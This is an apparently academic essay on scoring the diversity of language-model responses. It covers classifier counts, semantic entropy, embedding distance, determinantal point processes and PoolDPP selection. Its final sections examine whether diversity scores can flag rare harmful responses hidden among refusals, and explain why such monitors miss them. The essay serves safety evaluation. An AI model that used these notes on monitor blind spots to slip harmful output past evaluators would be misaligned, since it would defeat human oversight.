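Other scores sort responses into classes and count the classes. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names are equivalent. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier compares each new response with a random member of every existing class, and a response that matches none starts a new class. The score is the number of classes, which would be 1 for the rain answers and 4 for the date answers.

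In ten samples per prompt at temperature 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced an average of 1.76 different kinds of response, GPT-4o 2.88 and Llama-3.2-1B 6.74. These are older models, and the count ignores quality. Zhang and colleagues used a score that gives credit only to new kinds of response, weighted by a reward model's rating of each. Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.81 out of 10 on this measure, below GPT-4o's 3.27.

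The classifier's mistakes also affect the count. Zhang and colleagues report 79% accuracy on 100 held-out pairs in their main text and 71% in an appendix. If a classifier wrongly separated one equivalent pair in five, and its errors were independent, it would find at least two kinds in 87% of sets of ten equivalent responses. A difference between 1.8 and 2.0 kinds is therefore weak evidence that the responses differ in variety.

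Semantic entropy accounts for how common each kind of response is. If a share $p_c$ of the responses falls in meaning cluster $c$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which gives 0 for the rain answers and $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ for the date answers. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can estimate $p_c$ from them instead of counting. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) identifies an error in a well-known implementation by Kuhn and colleagues (2023), which averages $-\log p_c$ over clusters with equal weight. For two clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the correct entropy is 0.33 and the equal-weight average is 1.20.

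The results for the picnic answers are:

| Score | Rain answers | Date answers | More varied set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Rain |
| Self-BLEU, up to two words (low = varied) | 0.00 | 0.66 | Rain |
| Embedding distance (assumed similarities) | 0.30 | 0.15 | Rain |
| Vendi Score (assumed similarities) | 2.18 | 1.61 | Rain |
| NLI score (ideal classifier) | 0 | 2 | Date |
| Number of kinds | 1 | 4 | Date |
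| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.39 | Date |

Someone planning the picnic would agree with the last three rows, but the first two might be more useful for checking whether a writing assistant repeats its phrasing.

This disagreement occurred in the Olmo 3 results. When the final Think model answered school maths problems without reasoning first, its embedding distance barely changed, but its NLI score rose from 0.70 to 0.87. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the model was producing more varied wrong answers. Embedding distance can miss such variety because two worked solutions that differ in one number can have nearly the same embedding.

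### What sixteen samples can show

Sixteen samples can contain at most sixteen kinds of response. If a model chose evenly among $N$ kinds, the expected number of kinds in $n$ samples would be $N\big[1 - (1 - 1/N)^n\big]$. With sixteen samples, this is 11.2 for 20 kinds, 14.9 for 100 and 15.9 for 1,000, so the tenfold increase from 100 to 1,000 adds only about one to the expected count.

The number of samples also limits estimates of semantic entropy. Sixteen samples can give at most $\log 16 \approx 2.77$, while 100 equally likely kinds of response have an entropy of $\log 100 \approx 4.61$. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares estimates from 5 to 100 samples with a reference value computed from the model's probabilities. It finds that counting clusters typically underestimates entropy at the usual sample sizes, and proposes a corrected estimator.

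The Vendi Score can't exceed the number of samples either, and the entropy it is computed from is too low on average. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) finds that fewer than 10,000 samples are enough for the score to converge if the similarity function corresponds to vectors of bounded dimension, as cosine similarity between embeddings does. In the paper's experiments, the score did not converge with a Gaussian similarity function, which corresponds to vectors of infinite dimension. Neither finding shows that sixteen samples are enough for a broad distribution.

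On the wording scores, by contrast, larger samples look less varied. If the model gave each of the four date answers twice, Distinct-1 would fall from 0.50 to 0.25, although the number of kinds would still be four. Self-BLEU tends to rise with sample size because each response has more references to match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) compares each of 1,000 sentences with the other 999 and notes that the original description of self-BLEU doesn't make clear how many sentences it used. Without that number, the two sets of scores can't be compared.

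Averages over pairs avoid this bias. The average embedding distance between pairs of responses in a sample is an unbiased estimate of the expected distance between two independent responses from the model. But it is insensitive to rare kinds of response. Suppose a model almost always gives the same response, but with probability 7 in a million gives an unrelated one at distance 1 from it. The rare response raises the expected distance by about 14 in a million, which is far too little to notice even with a very large sample.

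### Agreement with human readers

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether scores respond to variety of content. They asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, and then to choose one response and rephrase it five times. This gave 200 sets for each of three tasks, half varied in content and half only in wording. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the type of set. Because there are only two types, a score without ties that separated them perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.87.

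| Score | Story endings | Replies to comments | Three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human rating of the whole set | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

When Tevet and Berant varied the content of the responses, embeddings tracked the variation much better than word counts did, and human raters did better still. But Distinct-n tracked variety better than human ratings did on all three tasks when they varied the sampling temperature instead, with correlations to temperature of 0.76 to 0.91 against 0.69 to 0.81. They infer that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. An increase in Distinct-n at a higher temperature is therefore weak evidence that the responses contain new ideas.

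*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found less support for embeddings. Eight annotators judged 90 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with their ratings of similarity in meaning and 0.140 with their ratings of similarity in form, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. For meaning, a method that uses the same encoder but matches individual sentences reached 0.606, and even BLEU reached 0.538. In one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.852, the annotators rated the overall similarity 2 out of 5.

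The two studies' results on word overlap probably differ because the researchers built their test sets differently. Tevet and Berant's workers reworded the same content, which removes the overlap that BLEU measures. Most of Qiu and colleagues' pairs were ordinary model responses, in which shared wording often accompanies shared content. The gap between 0.417 and 0.538 is also uncertain, with only 90 pairs.

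Qiu and colleagues found that form, or how the words are arranged, also predicted how similar readers found two responses overall, with a partial correlation of 0.326 after controlling for meaning. Meaning had a partial correlation of 0.714 after controlling for form. The best single predictor of perceived similarity in form was whether both responses used lists, but this had a correlation of only 0.139 with embedding similarity.

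The content test used sets of five responses and Qiu and colleagues used pairs, so neither study validates a score on sets of sixteen. Human ratings can't easily provide that validation, because people in Tevet and Berant's pilot experiments had difficulty judging sets of more than ten. They also rated varied but badly written sets as less diverse unless told to ignore quality.

### Repetition that a single score hides

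One tuned Olmo 3 model's stories had more varied wording but more similar embeddings, which shows that one score can miss a loss that another detects. The rise in EAD may not mean that the stories differed more from each other, though, because EAD pools all sixteen stories and also rises if a model repeats itself less within each story. The NLI score stayed above 1 for the final Think and Instruct models, which means that the classifier still found more contradiction than entailment between stories. But Karouzos and colleagues compared sentences at the same position in each story, and two stories with similar plots can easily contradict each other in their details.

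Diversity measures can also move in opposite directions over time. Qiu and colleagues applied 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style to 15 open-weight models, one from each of five families in 2024, 2025 and 2026, using at least 30 responses per model to each of 279 prompts. Among the measures that changed significantly, responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of 22, while responses from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, which alone would suggest that models are converging, but the sentence-matching distance rose by 9.6%. The models also differed more in how they ended their responses. Model size and architecture varied across the releases, so the comparison doesn't show what caused these trends.

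The scores can miss repetition even within one model's fiction. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) argues that word counts and embedding distances don't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines two such properties, a story's emotional arc and its type of opening. Variety in both collapsed even when the model was trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to training that amplified implicit preferences in the reward signal.

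This result matters for any method that trains a model to increase a diversity score. Stories about a sailor, a baker and an astronaut can be far apart in embedding space even if they all move from loss to quiet hope. An evaluator who suspects this kind of repetition can label each story's arc or opening and compute the entropy of the labels, which doesn't depend on the embeddings. If fourteen of sixteen stories open with the weather and two with dialogue, the entropy is 0.38 and its exponential, the effective number of openings, is 1.5.

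## The determinant as a diversity score

Average embedding distance compares responses two at a time. The determinantal score uses the same similarity matrix but depends on the whole set at once. It equals the squared volume of the parallelepiped spanned by the embeddings, so it is large when the vectors point in very different directions and close to zero when one of them is close to a linear combination of the others.

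### From area to volume

Take two vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ at an angle $\theta$, and write $L_{ij}$ for the dot product of $v_i$ and $v_j$. The determinant of their similarity matrix is

$$L_{11}L_{22} - L_{12}^2 = \|v_1\|^2 \|v_2\|^2 (1 - \cos^2\theta) = \big(\|v_1\| \, \|v_2\| \sin\theta\big)^2.$$

The parallelogram with sides $v_1$ and $v_2$ has base $\|v_1\|$ and height $\|v_2\|\sin\theta$, so the determinant is the square of its area. If both vectors have length 1, the determinant depends only on the angle $\theta$ between them. It is 1 for perpendicular vectors, 0.96 for a cosine of 0.2, 0.19 for a cosine of 0.9 and 0 for two copies of the same vector.

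A third vector turns the parallelogram into a slanted box and multiplies the determinant by the squared distance from that vector to the plane of the first two. Each further vector likewise multiplies the determinant by its squared distance from the span of the earlier ones, which is the set of all linear combinations of those vectors. The order of the vectors doesn't affect the product. A single vector close to the span of the others makes the product small, however far apart the rest are.

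### The process behind the score

The score comes from a probability model called a determinantal point process, which picks a random subset from a fixed collection of items. The standard introduction for machine learning is by Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning*. The probability of picking exactly the subset $S$ is

$$P(S) = \frac{\det(L_S)}{\det(L + I)},$$

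where $L_S$ contains the rows and columns of $L$ that belong to $S$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The denominator equals the sum of $\det(L_S)$ over all subsets, including the empty one, whose determinant is 1 by convention. The model arose in quantum physics, where it exactly describes certain particles that repel one another. Kulesza and Taskar apply it to search results, to sentences for a summary and to the detection of human poses in images. In each case, including one item makes similar items less likely.

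Suppose someone asks for something to do on a free afternoon and the collection contains three answers: "Bake bread", "Bake a loaf" and "Read a novel". The baking answers have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.2 with the novel answer. The determinant is 1 for the empty set and for each single answer, 0.19 for the baking pair, 0.96 for each mixed pair and 0.18 for all three. Dividing each determinant by their sum, 6.29, gives the probability of drawing that set. Both baking answers appear together in 6% of draws, compared with 14% if each appeared just as often as it does now but independently of the other.

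The process also returns no answers in 16% of draws. A fixed-size version, the k-DPP, avoids this by allowing only subsets of exactly $k$ items. For $k = 2$, it returns the baking pair 9% of the time and each mixed pair 45% of the time, whereas uniform sampling would return each pair a third of the time. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses the k-DPP for sets of responses and notes that multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change its probabilities. In the ordinary process, multiplying the matrix by 10 would raise the chance of getting all three answers from 3% to 43%.

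### Length for quality, direction for difference

The vectors can also carry a quality rating. If response $y$ has a unit embedding $\phi(y)$ and a quality $\kappa(y)$, the process can use the vector $\sqrt{\kappa(y)}\,\phi(y)$, whose direction represents the content of the response and whose length represents its quality. The determinant then splits into two factors:

$$\det(L_S) = \Big(\prod_{y \in S} \kappa(y)\Big) \times \det\big(\Phi_S^\top \Phi_S\big),$$

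where the columns of $\Phi_S$ are the unit embeddings of the set. The first factor depends only on quality and the second only on diversity.

The scale of the quality rating determines how much diversity matters. If the novel has quality 1 and both baking answers have quality $\kappa$, a mixed pair scores $0.96\kappa$ and the baking pair scores $0.19\kappa^2$. The baking pair scores higher once $\kappa$ exceeds about 5, so two good answers that are almost the same can outscore a good answer paired with a different, weaker one.

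*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* controls this trade-off with a temperature $T$ and reports that $T = 1$ is rarely the best setting. It measures the quality of a response $y$ as $p(y)^{1/T}$, where $p(y)$ is the probability of the whole response under the language model. The choice of $T$ greatly affects the relative quality of rare responses. If one response is 10,000 times less likely than another, its quality is 10,000 times lower at $T = 1$ but only 17% lower at $T = 50$.

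An evaluator who wants to measure diversity alone can set every response's quality to 1. This requires scaling the embeddings to unit length, because an encoder's raw vectors can differ in length for reasons unrelated to quality.

### A score, a random draw and a best set

Computing the determinant of an existing set is different from drawing a set from the process or searching for the set with the highest determinant. An evaluator who draws sixteen independent responses from a model and computes their determinant has scored a set without using the process. In the afternoon example, the baking pair scores 0.19, random draws of two return it 9% of the time, and a search for the best pair never returns it.

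The exact algorithm for drawing $k$ items first picks $k$ eigenvectors of the similarity matrix at random, favouring those with large eigenvalues. It then picks items one at a time, each with probability proportional to the squared length of its vector's projection onto the space spanned by those eigenvectors. After each pick, it removes that item's direction from the space, which leaves similar items with little chance of selection. Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large collection), so programs usually add items greedily.

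How often a response appears in draws from the process is a poor guide to its probability under the language model. Suppose the model gives one of the two baking answers 99% of the time and the novel 1% of the time. If all three answers have equal quality in the collection, draws of two answers from the process would include the novel 91% of the time.

### Two tight pairs against four spread vectors

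Sets A and B each contain four unit vectors. Set A consists of two pairs, with a cosine of 0.99 within each pair and 0 across pairs. In set B, the cosine between any two vectors is 0.5.

In set A, two of the six pairwise distances are 0.01 and four are 1, for an average of 0.67. In set B, all six are 0.5. The determinant is the product of each vector's squared distance from the span of the vectors before it. This is $1 \times 0.0199 \times 1 \times 0.0199 \approx 0.0004$ for set A and $1 \times 0.75 \times 0.667 \times 0.625 = 0.3125$ for set B.

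| Score | Set A: two tight pairs | Set B: every cosine 0.5 | More varied set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.50 | A |
| Vendi Score | 2.1 | 2.9 | B |
| Determinant | 0.0004 | 0.3125 | B |

If the vectors represent answers, set A contains two unrelated answers, each given twice in slightly different words, and set B contains four partly related answers. A user who asked for four options would probably find set B more useful.

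Chen and colleagues observed the pattern of set A when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit. They compared training on quality alone with training that used either average pairwise distance or the determinant as a diversity reward. With average pairwise distance, two major cities dominated 100 sampled recommendations. The determinant produced the most varied recommendations of the three methods. The task was deliberately simple, but the result shows that a model can learn to exploit the weakness of average distance during training.

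Set B scores higher partly because the determinant depends on squared cosines, which penalise moderate similarity less than plain cosines do. Averaging $1 - \cos^2\theta$ over pairs also puts set B ahead, at 0.75 against 0.67, even though that average doesn't measure volume.

Chen and colleagues also point out that the determinant detects responses confined to a space of few dimensions. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have an average distance of 1.5, while three perpendicular vectors have an average distance of 1. The determinant is 0 for the first set and 1 for the second. But it is also 0 for two vectors that point in opposite directions, just as it is for two identical vectors. If an encoder represented agreement and disagreement as opposite directions, the determinant for a "yes" and a "no" would be 0, the same as for two copies of one answer.

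### Duplicates, set size and dimension

Two identical responses make the determinant zero, whatever else the set contains. Sixteen refusals that include one exact repeat score the same as sixteen copies of one refusal. Repeats are common after diversity collapse, so the score often can't distinguish a mild collapse from a severe one. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* reports a related problem with pools of 200 database queries. In 461 of 10,000 pools, no three queries had a determinant above zero, so the paper left out one of its comparison methods on that task.

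Near-duplicates make the score very small but not zero, so researchers usually report its logarithm. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* gives an average log-determinant of −20.0 for ten sampled solutions to a GSM8K maths problem, or a determinant of about two billionths. Ten vectors would have this determinant if every pair had a cosine of about 0.915. For ten continuations of web text sampled at temperature 1, the average was −5.1, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.53 for every pair. The two figures come from different encoders, so their difference doesn't show how much more alike the maths solutions are.

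Scores are comparable only between sets of the same size. Adding a unit vector multiplies the determinant by the vector's squared distance from the span of the existing vectors, which is at most 1, so the score cannot rise as the set grows. Four vectors with every cosine at 0.5 score 0.3125, but sixteen such vectors score only 0.00026, which is lower than the score of the two tight pairs in set A. Taking the $n$th root for a set of $n$ vectors narrows the gap, but the two scores still differ, at 0.75 and 0.60.

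A set with more responses than the embedding has dimensions always scores zero, because at least one vector must lie in the span of the others. With 384-dimensional embeddings, this isn't a problem for sixteen responses, but each set of 10,000 responses that Angell and colleagues collected would score zero regardless of content.

### What adding the identity changes

The logarithm of a determinant close to zero is a very large negative number, and Chen and colleagues found that such values made training unstable. They therefore use $\log\det(L + I)$. Adding the identity matrix is equivalent to giving each response an extra direction of its own, perpendicular to everything else. Every squared length doubles and every cosine halves, so exact copies have a cosine of 0.5 and no longer reduce the volume to zero.

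Chen and colleagues show that this logarithm lies between 0 and $k$ for $k$ unit vectors. A tighter range follows from the determinant itself, which is smallest, at $k + 1$, when the vectors are identical and largest, at $2^k$, when they are perpendicular. The determinant for four vectors is therefore between 5 and 16. Set A scores 9.12 and set B 11.81, so set B still scores higher, but by 30% instead of a factor of nearly 800.

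The gap shrinks because $\det(L + I)$ adds up the determinants of all subsets. For set B, the empty set contributes 1, the single vectors 4, the pairs 4.5, the triples 2 and the full set 0.3125. The full set's determinant, which was the original score, makes up less than 3% of the new score, and the rest comes from smaller subsets.

Adding the identity can reverse a ranking. Set C contains three perpendicular vectors and a copy of one of them. Its ordinary determinant is 0, below set B's 0.3125. With the identity added, set C scores 12.00 and set B scores 11.81. Adding only half the identity puts set B ahead again, by 3.00 to 2.81. Set C represents three unrelated answers and a repeat, and set B represents four partly related answers, so neither ranking is plainly wrong. The weight on the identity determines how heavily the score penalises repetition.

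Adding the identity matrix also reverses the effect of set size, so each additional response now increases the score. Four copies of one answer score 5 while two unrelated answers score 4, so comparisons still require sets of equal size.

For an evaluator looking for rare harmful responses, the more important comparison is between batches of refusals. Suppose the first batch contains sixteen refusals, and every pair has a cosine of 0.95. The second batch replaces one of those refusals with a response that has a cosine of 0 to each of the others. The third contains only refusals, but their wording varies slightly more, and every pair has a cosine of 0.90.

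| Batch of sixteen | $\det(L)$, relative to the first batch | $\det(L + I)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, cosine 0.95 | 1 | 33.8 |
| Fifteen refusals and one unrelated response | 19 | 60.6 |
| Refusals, cosine 0.90 | 31,000 | 64.7 |

Slightly looser wording raises the ordinary determinant far more than one completely unrelated response does. Adding the identity matrix removes most of this distortion, but the third batch still scores slightly higher than the second.

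### The choice of similarity function

The determinant also depends on the kernel, the function that turns two embeddings into a similarity. Chen and colleagues mostly use the dot product but also test a Gaussian kernel. For unit vectors, the Gaussian kernel gives a similarity of $\exp(-(1 - \cos\theta)/s)$, where the width $s$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. At $s = 0.1$, the determinant is 0.03 for set A and 1.00 for set B. At $s = 0.001$, it is 1.00 for both, because even vectors with a cosine of 0.99 count as almost completely different.

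A Gaussian kernel removes the limit on set size, since any number of distinct vectors has a determinant above zero. It also distinguishes opposite vectors from identical ones, though exact duplicates still give a determinant of zero. The choice of $s$ sets how different two responses must be to count as separate, whereas with the dot product this depends entirely on the encoder.

### Testing what the encoder separates

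On open-ended text, the choice of encoder may matter little. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* ranked 25 ways of producing sets of ten continuations of web text by log-determinant, using a small encoder, MiniLM-L6, and a larger one, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.979. But the small encoder's ranking also had a correlation of 0.946 with Distinct-1, which only counts different words. The agreement between encoders therefore doesn't show that they measure variety in meaning separately from variety in wording.

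To examine this more directly, the paper tested the encoders on maths solutions and database queries that a language model had written, editing each text in two ways. A critical edit changes the answer or result. In a maths solution, it either replaces the final answer or swaps an arithmetic operator, such as plus for minus, and adjusts the answer to match. In a query, it changes a condition. A surface edit leaves the answer or result unchanged and alters only details such as list markers, connecting words, letter case or spacing.

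The measure of separation is the probability that a randomly chosen critical edit moves its text's embedding further than a randomly chosen surface edit moves another text's embedding. A value of 1 means critical edits always move the embedding further, and 0.5 means the encoder doesn't distinguish the two types of edit. A value below 0.5 means surface edits usually move the embedding further.

| Encoder | Changed final answer | Changed operator | Changed query |
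|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.002 | 0.111 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.051 | 0.353 | 0.740 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B with an instruction | 0.151 | 0.842 | 0.892 |

For the larger encoder without an instruction, a surface edit moved the embedding further than a changed answer did about 95% of the time. A determinant computed with this encoder would therefore tend to be higher for two wordings of the same solution than for two nearly identical solutions with different answers. This fits the Olmo 3 results, where embedding distance did not capture the variety among wrong answers.

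The instruction in the last row was to represent the final answer and the arithmetic operations and to ignore wording. With it, the encoder separated changed operators much better, but a changed final answer still moved the embedding less than a surface edit did in most comparisons. The perfect result for MiniLM-L6 on queries is less impressive than it looks, because the surface edits there changed only letter case and spacing. This encoder discards both, so the edits did not move the embedding.

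The maths test is somewhat demanding for the encoders, because changing an answer can alter a single number while a surface edit can alter several words. But sampled responses also differ in many incidental words, so a score meant to find different answers must handle the same imbalance. The test used texts from only one language model and measured single edits, so it does not show how well each encoder separates whole responses written independently.

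An evaluator could adapt the test to harmful responses by making two edited copies of each refusal, one with a working harmful instruction added and one with the apology rephrased. If rephrasing the apology usually changed the embedding more than adding the instruction did, a high determinant for a batch of responses would be more likely to reflect varied apologies than a harmful answer.

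## Choosing diverse responses from a sample

A user who wants ten different ideas can sample 400 responses from a tuned model and keep the ten that differ most from one another. Selecting responses doesn't change the model, so it doesn't restore any probability that tuning removed. It can still show the user unusual responses if they are likely enough to appear among the 400. Whether it can also find a rare harmful response depends mainly on the pool, the full set of sampled responses that a method selects from.

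### The pool sets the limit

A selection method can only return responses that are in the pool, whatever kernel or score it uses. A kind of response with probability $p$ appears at least once in a pool of $N$ independent draws with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

No selection method can return that kind of response more often than this. Selection can therefore reduce how many responses someone has to read or judge, but not how many the model has to generate.

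The table compares the chance of seeing a given kind of response in ten plain draws with the highest chance any selection method could achieve from a larger pool.

| Probability of the response | Ten plain draws | Best selection from 400 | Best selection from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 98.2% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10% | 3.9% | 63% |
| 7 in a million | 0.007% | 0.28% | 6.8% |

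When alternative responses each appear in around 1 in 100 samples, good selection could undo much of the diversity collapse that a user notices. But selection can only choose from responses already in the pool, and if a response appears in 1 in 10,000 samples, an evaluator needs about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of getting it at least once.

The formula assumes independent draws, but stochastic beam search, one of the methods that *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* uses for comparison, draws texts without replacement. Suppose one refusal text has probability 0.95 and a harmful response has probability 0.0001. After the refusal is drawn, each further draw is harmful with probability 0.002, and sixteen draws contain a harmful response about 3% of the time instead of 0.16%. This advantage mostly disappears if the model words its refusals in thousands of ways. It comes from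 how the responses are drawn, not from selection.

A sample can contain evidence about what it lacks. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* tests estimators of the number of distinct meanings, including those missing from the sample. But these estimators do not indicate whether the missing responses are harmful, and they need some variety in the sample. For example, the classical Good–Turing estimate sets the total probability of unseen kinds equal to the share of draws whose kind appeared exactly once, so it is zero for a sample of sixteen refusals of the same kind.

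### How PoolDPP selects

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* proposes PoolDPP, which uses the k-DPP to choose $k$ responses from a pool of $N$ sampled responses, with a quality term based on each response's probability. The random version draws a set from the k-DPP after dividing each response's quality by its sampling probability, so that frequently sampled responses don't count twice. The greedy version looks for the set with the highest determinant.

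The paper proves that the random version approaches an ideal process that chooses among all possible responses. The KL divergence from the ideal process to PoolDPP is at most

$$\frac{k^2 \rho}{N - k + 1},$$

where $\rho$ is at least 1 and grows when the ideal process includes responses that the model rarely samples. Suppose the ideal process would put a response of probability 0.0001 in every set of ten. That response alone contributes 100 to $\rho$, and the bound doesn't fall to 0.1 until the pool holds about 100,000 responses. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the pool limit and offers no way around it.

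Even a slight shift towards rare responses can greatly increase the number of responses needed. On GSM8K maths problems, a sharper form of the bound reaches 0.1 with about 3,500 responses when the quality term uses a temperature of 1, and with about 941,000 at a temperature of 1.05. These figures assume that the texts in the experiment's pools are the only possible responses. Those texts account for only 0.17% of the model's probability on a typical problem, so the true numbers could be higher.

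The greedy version works well for choosing responses from a pool. The next table compares sets of ten continuations of web text at nearly equal quality, where quality is the average log-probability under the model. The k-means method groups the pool's embeddings into ten clusters and takes the most probable response from each.

| Method | Quality | Log-determinant | Log-determinant, other encoder |
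|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, temperature 0.6 | −39.6 | −8.4 | −8.3 |
| K-means on a pool of 400 | −39.8 | −4.7 | −5.5 |
| PoolDPP, greedy, on a pool of 400 | −39.7 | −2.3 | −3.8 |

PoolDPP maximises the determinant, so its high determinant is expected. The last column is better evidence because PoolDPP did not use that encoder to choose responses. The quality measure is more doubtful because it gives higher scores to more probable text, and after preference tuning the most probable text is whatever the tuning favoured. The random version did worse than K-means at intermediate levels of diversity, but it has the advantage of giving different sets on repeated runs.

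Sampling took nearly all the time. For a pool of 400 short continuations on one A100 graphics processor, sampling took about 20 seconds, embedding 0.2 seconds and greedy selection 0.013 seconds. At the same speed, the 30,000 draws needed for a response that occurs once in 10,000 draws would take about 25 minutes per prompt, and longer responses would take more.

### Missing interpretations in Ambrosia

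Ambrosia is a set of ambiguous database requests, each with two or three correct interpretations. "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office" can mean employees whose managers work in New York, or New York employees who have managers. The PoolDPP experiment sampled a pool of 200 database queries for each of 100 requests and selected three from each pool. An interpretation counted as found only if a query returned exactly the same result as the annotated one.

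At the best sampling temperature, 1.3, the pools contained 42% of the correct interpretations on average. At temperature 1, they contained 38%, and 27% of the pools had none. A perfect selector could have kept every correct interpretation in a pool, since no request has more than three. The table gives the results of four selection methods. Recall is the share of correct interpretations found, and precision is the share of selected queries that are correct. The last column gives the share of the pool's correct interpretations that each method kept, computed for each request and then averaged.

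| Method | Recall | Precision | Share of pool's interpretations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three plain draws | 0.233 | 0.394 | 51% |
| K-means | 0.240 | 0.364 | 52% |
| PoolDPP, random | 0.244 | 0.375 | 53% |
| PoolDPP, greedy | 0.251 | 0.322 | 52% |

Plain draws already kept 51%, so choosing with PoolDPP, which kept 52–53%, helped very little. Greedy PoolDPP found 1.8 percentage points more of the correct interpretations than plain draws did, but its precision was 7 points lower. Its lead over K-means was too small to establish with 100 requests.

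Changes to the sampling made more difference. Doubling the pool from 100 to 200 queries at temperature 1 raised the share of correct interpretations it contained by 2.8 points. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.3 added 10 points, but at 1.5 the share fell because many queries were malformed. Most of the correct interpretations were missing from the pools, so better selection would not have found them.

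### Variety made of wrong answers

Selecting for diversity can also favor varied but incorrect solutions. On GSM8K, ten plain draws at temperature 1.2 included a correct solution 92.5% of the time, and pools of 100 did so 98.7% of the time. Greedy PoolDPP, set to give quality almost no weight, chose much more varied solutions, but its sets included a correct one 91.5% of the time, and the share of correct solutions within the sets fell from 68% to 50%.

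Comparing pairs of solutions within the chosen sets helps explain this. The two solutions gave different final answers in 12% of pairs from plain draws and 31% of pairs chosen by greedy PoolDPP. Since each problem has one right answer, at least one solution in such a pair is wrong. The share of pairs that reached the same answer by different reasoning rose only from 9% to 11%. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods used different sampling temperatures and a language model judged whether the reasoning differed, but it suggests that selection mostly added errors and did little to restore the variety among correct solutions that the Olmo 3 models had lost.

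Selection can help more when the pool often contains a correct answer that ten draws miss. On 100 harder problems from the MATH-500 set, plain draws included a correct solution 73.5% of the time and the pools 88.9%. Greedy PoolDPP reached 77.7%, with nearly all of the gain on the harder problems among these. K-means reached 76.3%, which was not reliably different from PoolDPP in this experiment. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) used the k-DPP to choose a varied set of reference questions and also found only a small improvement over choosing them at random.

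### One unusual response among sixteen

An evaluator might skip selection and use the diversity score itself to flag harmful responses, assuming that a harmful response among refusals makes the set more varied. Suppose a model gives sixteen identical refusals to one prompt, and gives fifteen identical refusals to another prompt along with one response whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0 to theirs.

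| Score | Sixteen refusals | Fifteen refusals, one unrelated response |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 0 | 0 |
| Determinant with the identity added | 17 | 32 |
| Vendi Score | 1 | 1.26 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0 | 0.125 |

The ordinary determinant is zero in both cases because of the repeated refusals. The unrelated response changes the other scores, but an equally unrelated harmless response, such as a soup recipe, would change them by the same amount. These scores would also return to the values in the first column if the model gave the same harmful answer sixteen times. The Vendi Score rises from 1 to 2 as the harmful share of such a batch grows from none to half, then falls back to 1 as it grows from half to all, so it can't rank prompts by query risk.

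Harmless oddities can also trigger the alarm. PoolDPP's choices on one maths problem included an answer in Russian and an empty template. If each response has a 0.01 probability of being such an oddity and a 0.0001 probability of being harmful, then 15% of batches of sixteen contain an oddity and 0.16% contain a harmful response. An evaluator who investigates every batch with an unusual response will find a harmful one in only about 1 in 90 of them. In the 99.84% of batches with no harmful response, the scores measure variation among harmless responses.

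Real refusals vary in wording, which makes the alarm even less reliable. As the earlier comparison of batches showed, slightly more varied wording can raise a determinant more than a single unrelated response does.

### Tests of variety as a warning sign

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that safety tuning suppresses harmful responses without eliminating them, so larger and more varied samples reveal more of them. This finding concerns which responses get sampled, and it doesn't make a high diversity score evidence of harm.

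Some researchers have tested variety among samples as a sign of factual error, which raises the same problem. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster when grouped by shared word pairs. Grouping by embeddings raised this to 79%. Scores based on differences between samples are the same for every such question, so they can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

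Drawing more samples reduced the single-cluster share only slightly, from 46% with three samples to 40% with ten, and raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered it only to 38%. The share varied widely between models in a smaller comparison across model families, from 28.5% for Qwen3-14B to 1.0% for a tuned Mistral-7B.

Low variety can also be a warning sign. *Propaganda AI* (2025) describes an audit that treated a prompt as suspicious when a model's six responses nearly all had the same meaning and four other models disagreed with that model. An evaluator who investigated only varied sets of responses would miss these cases.

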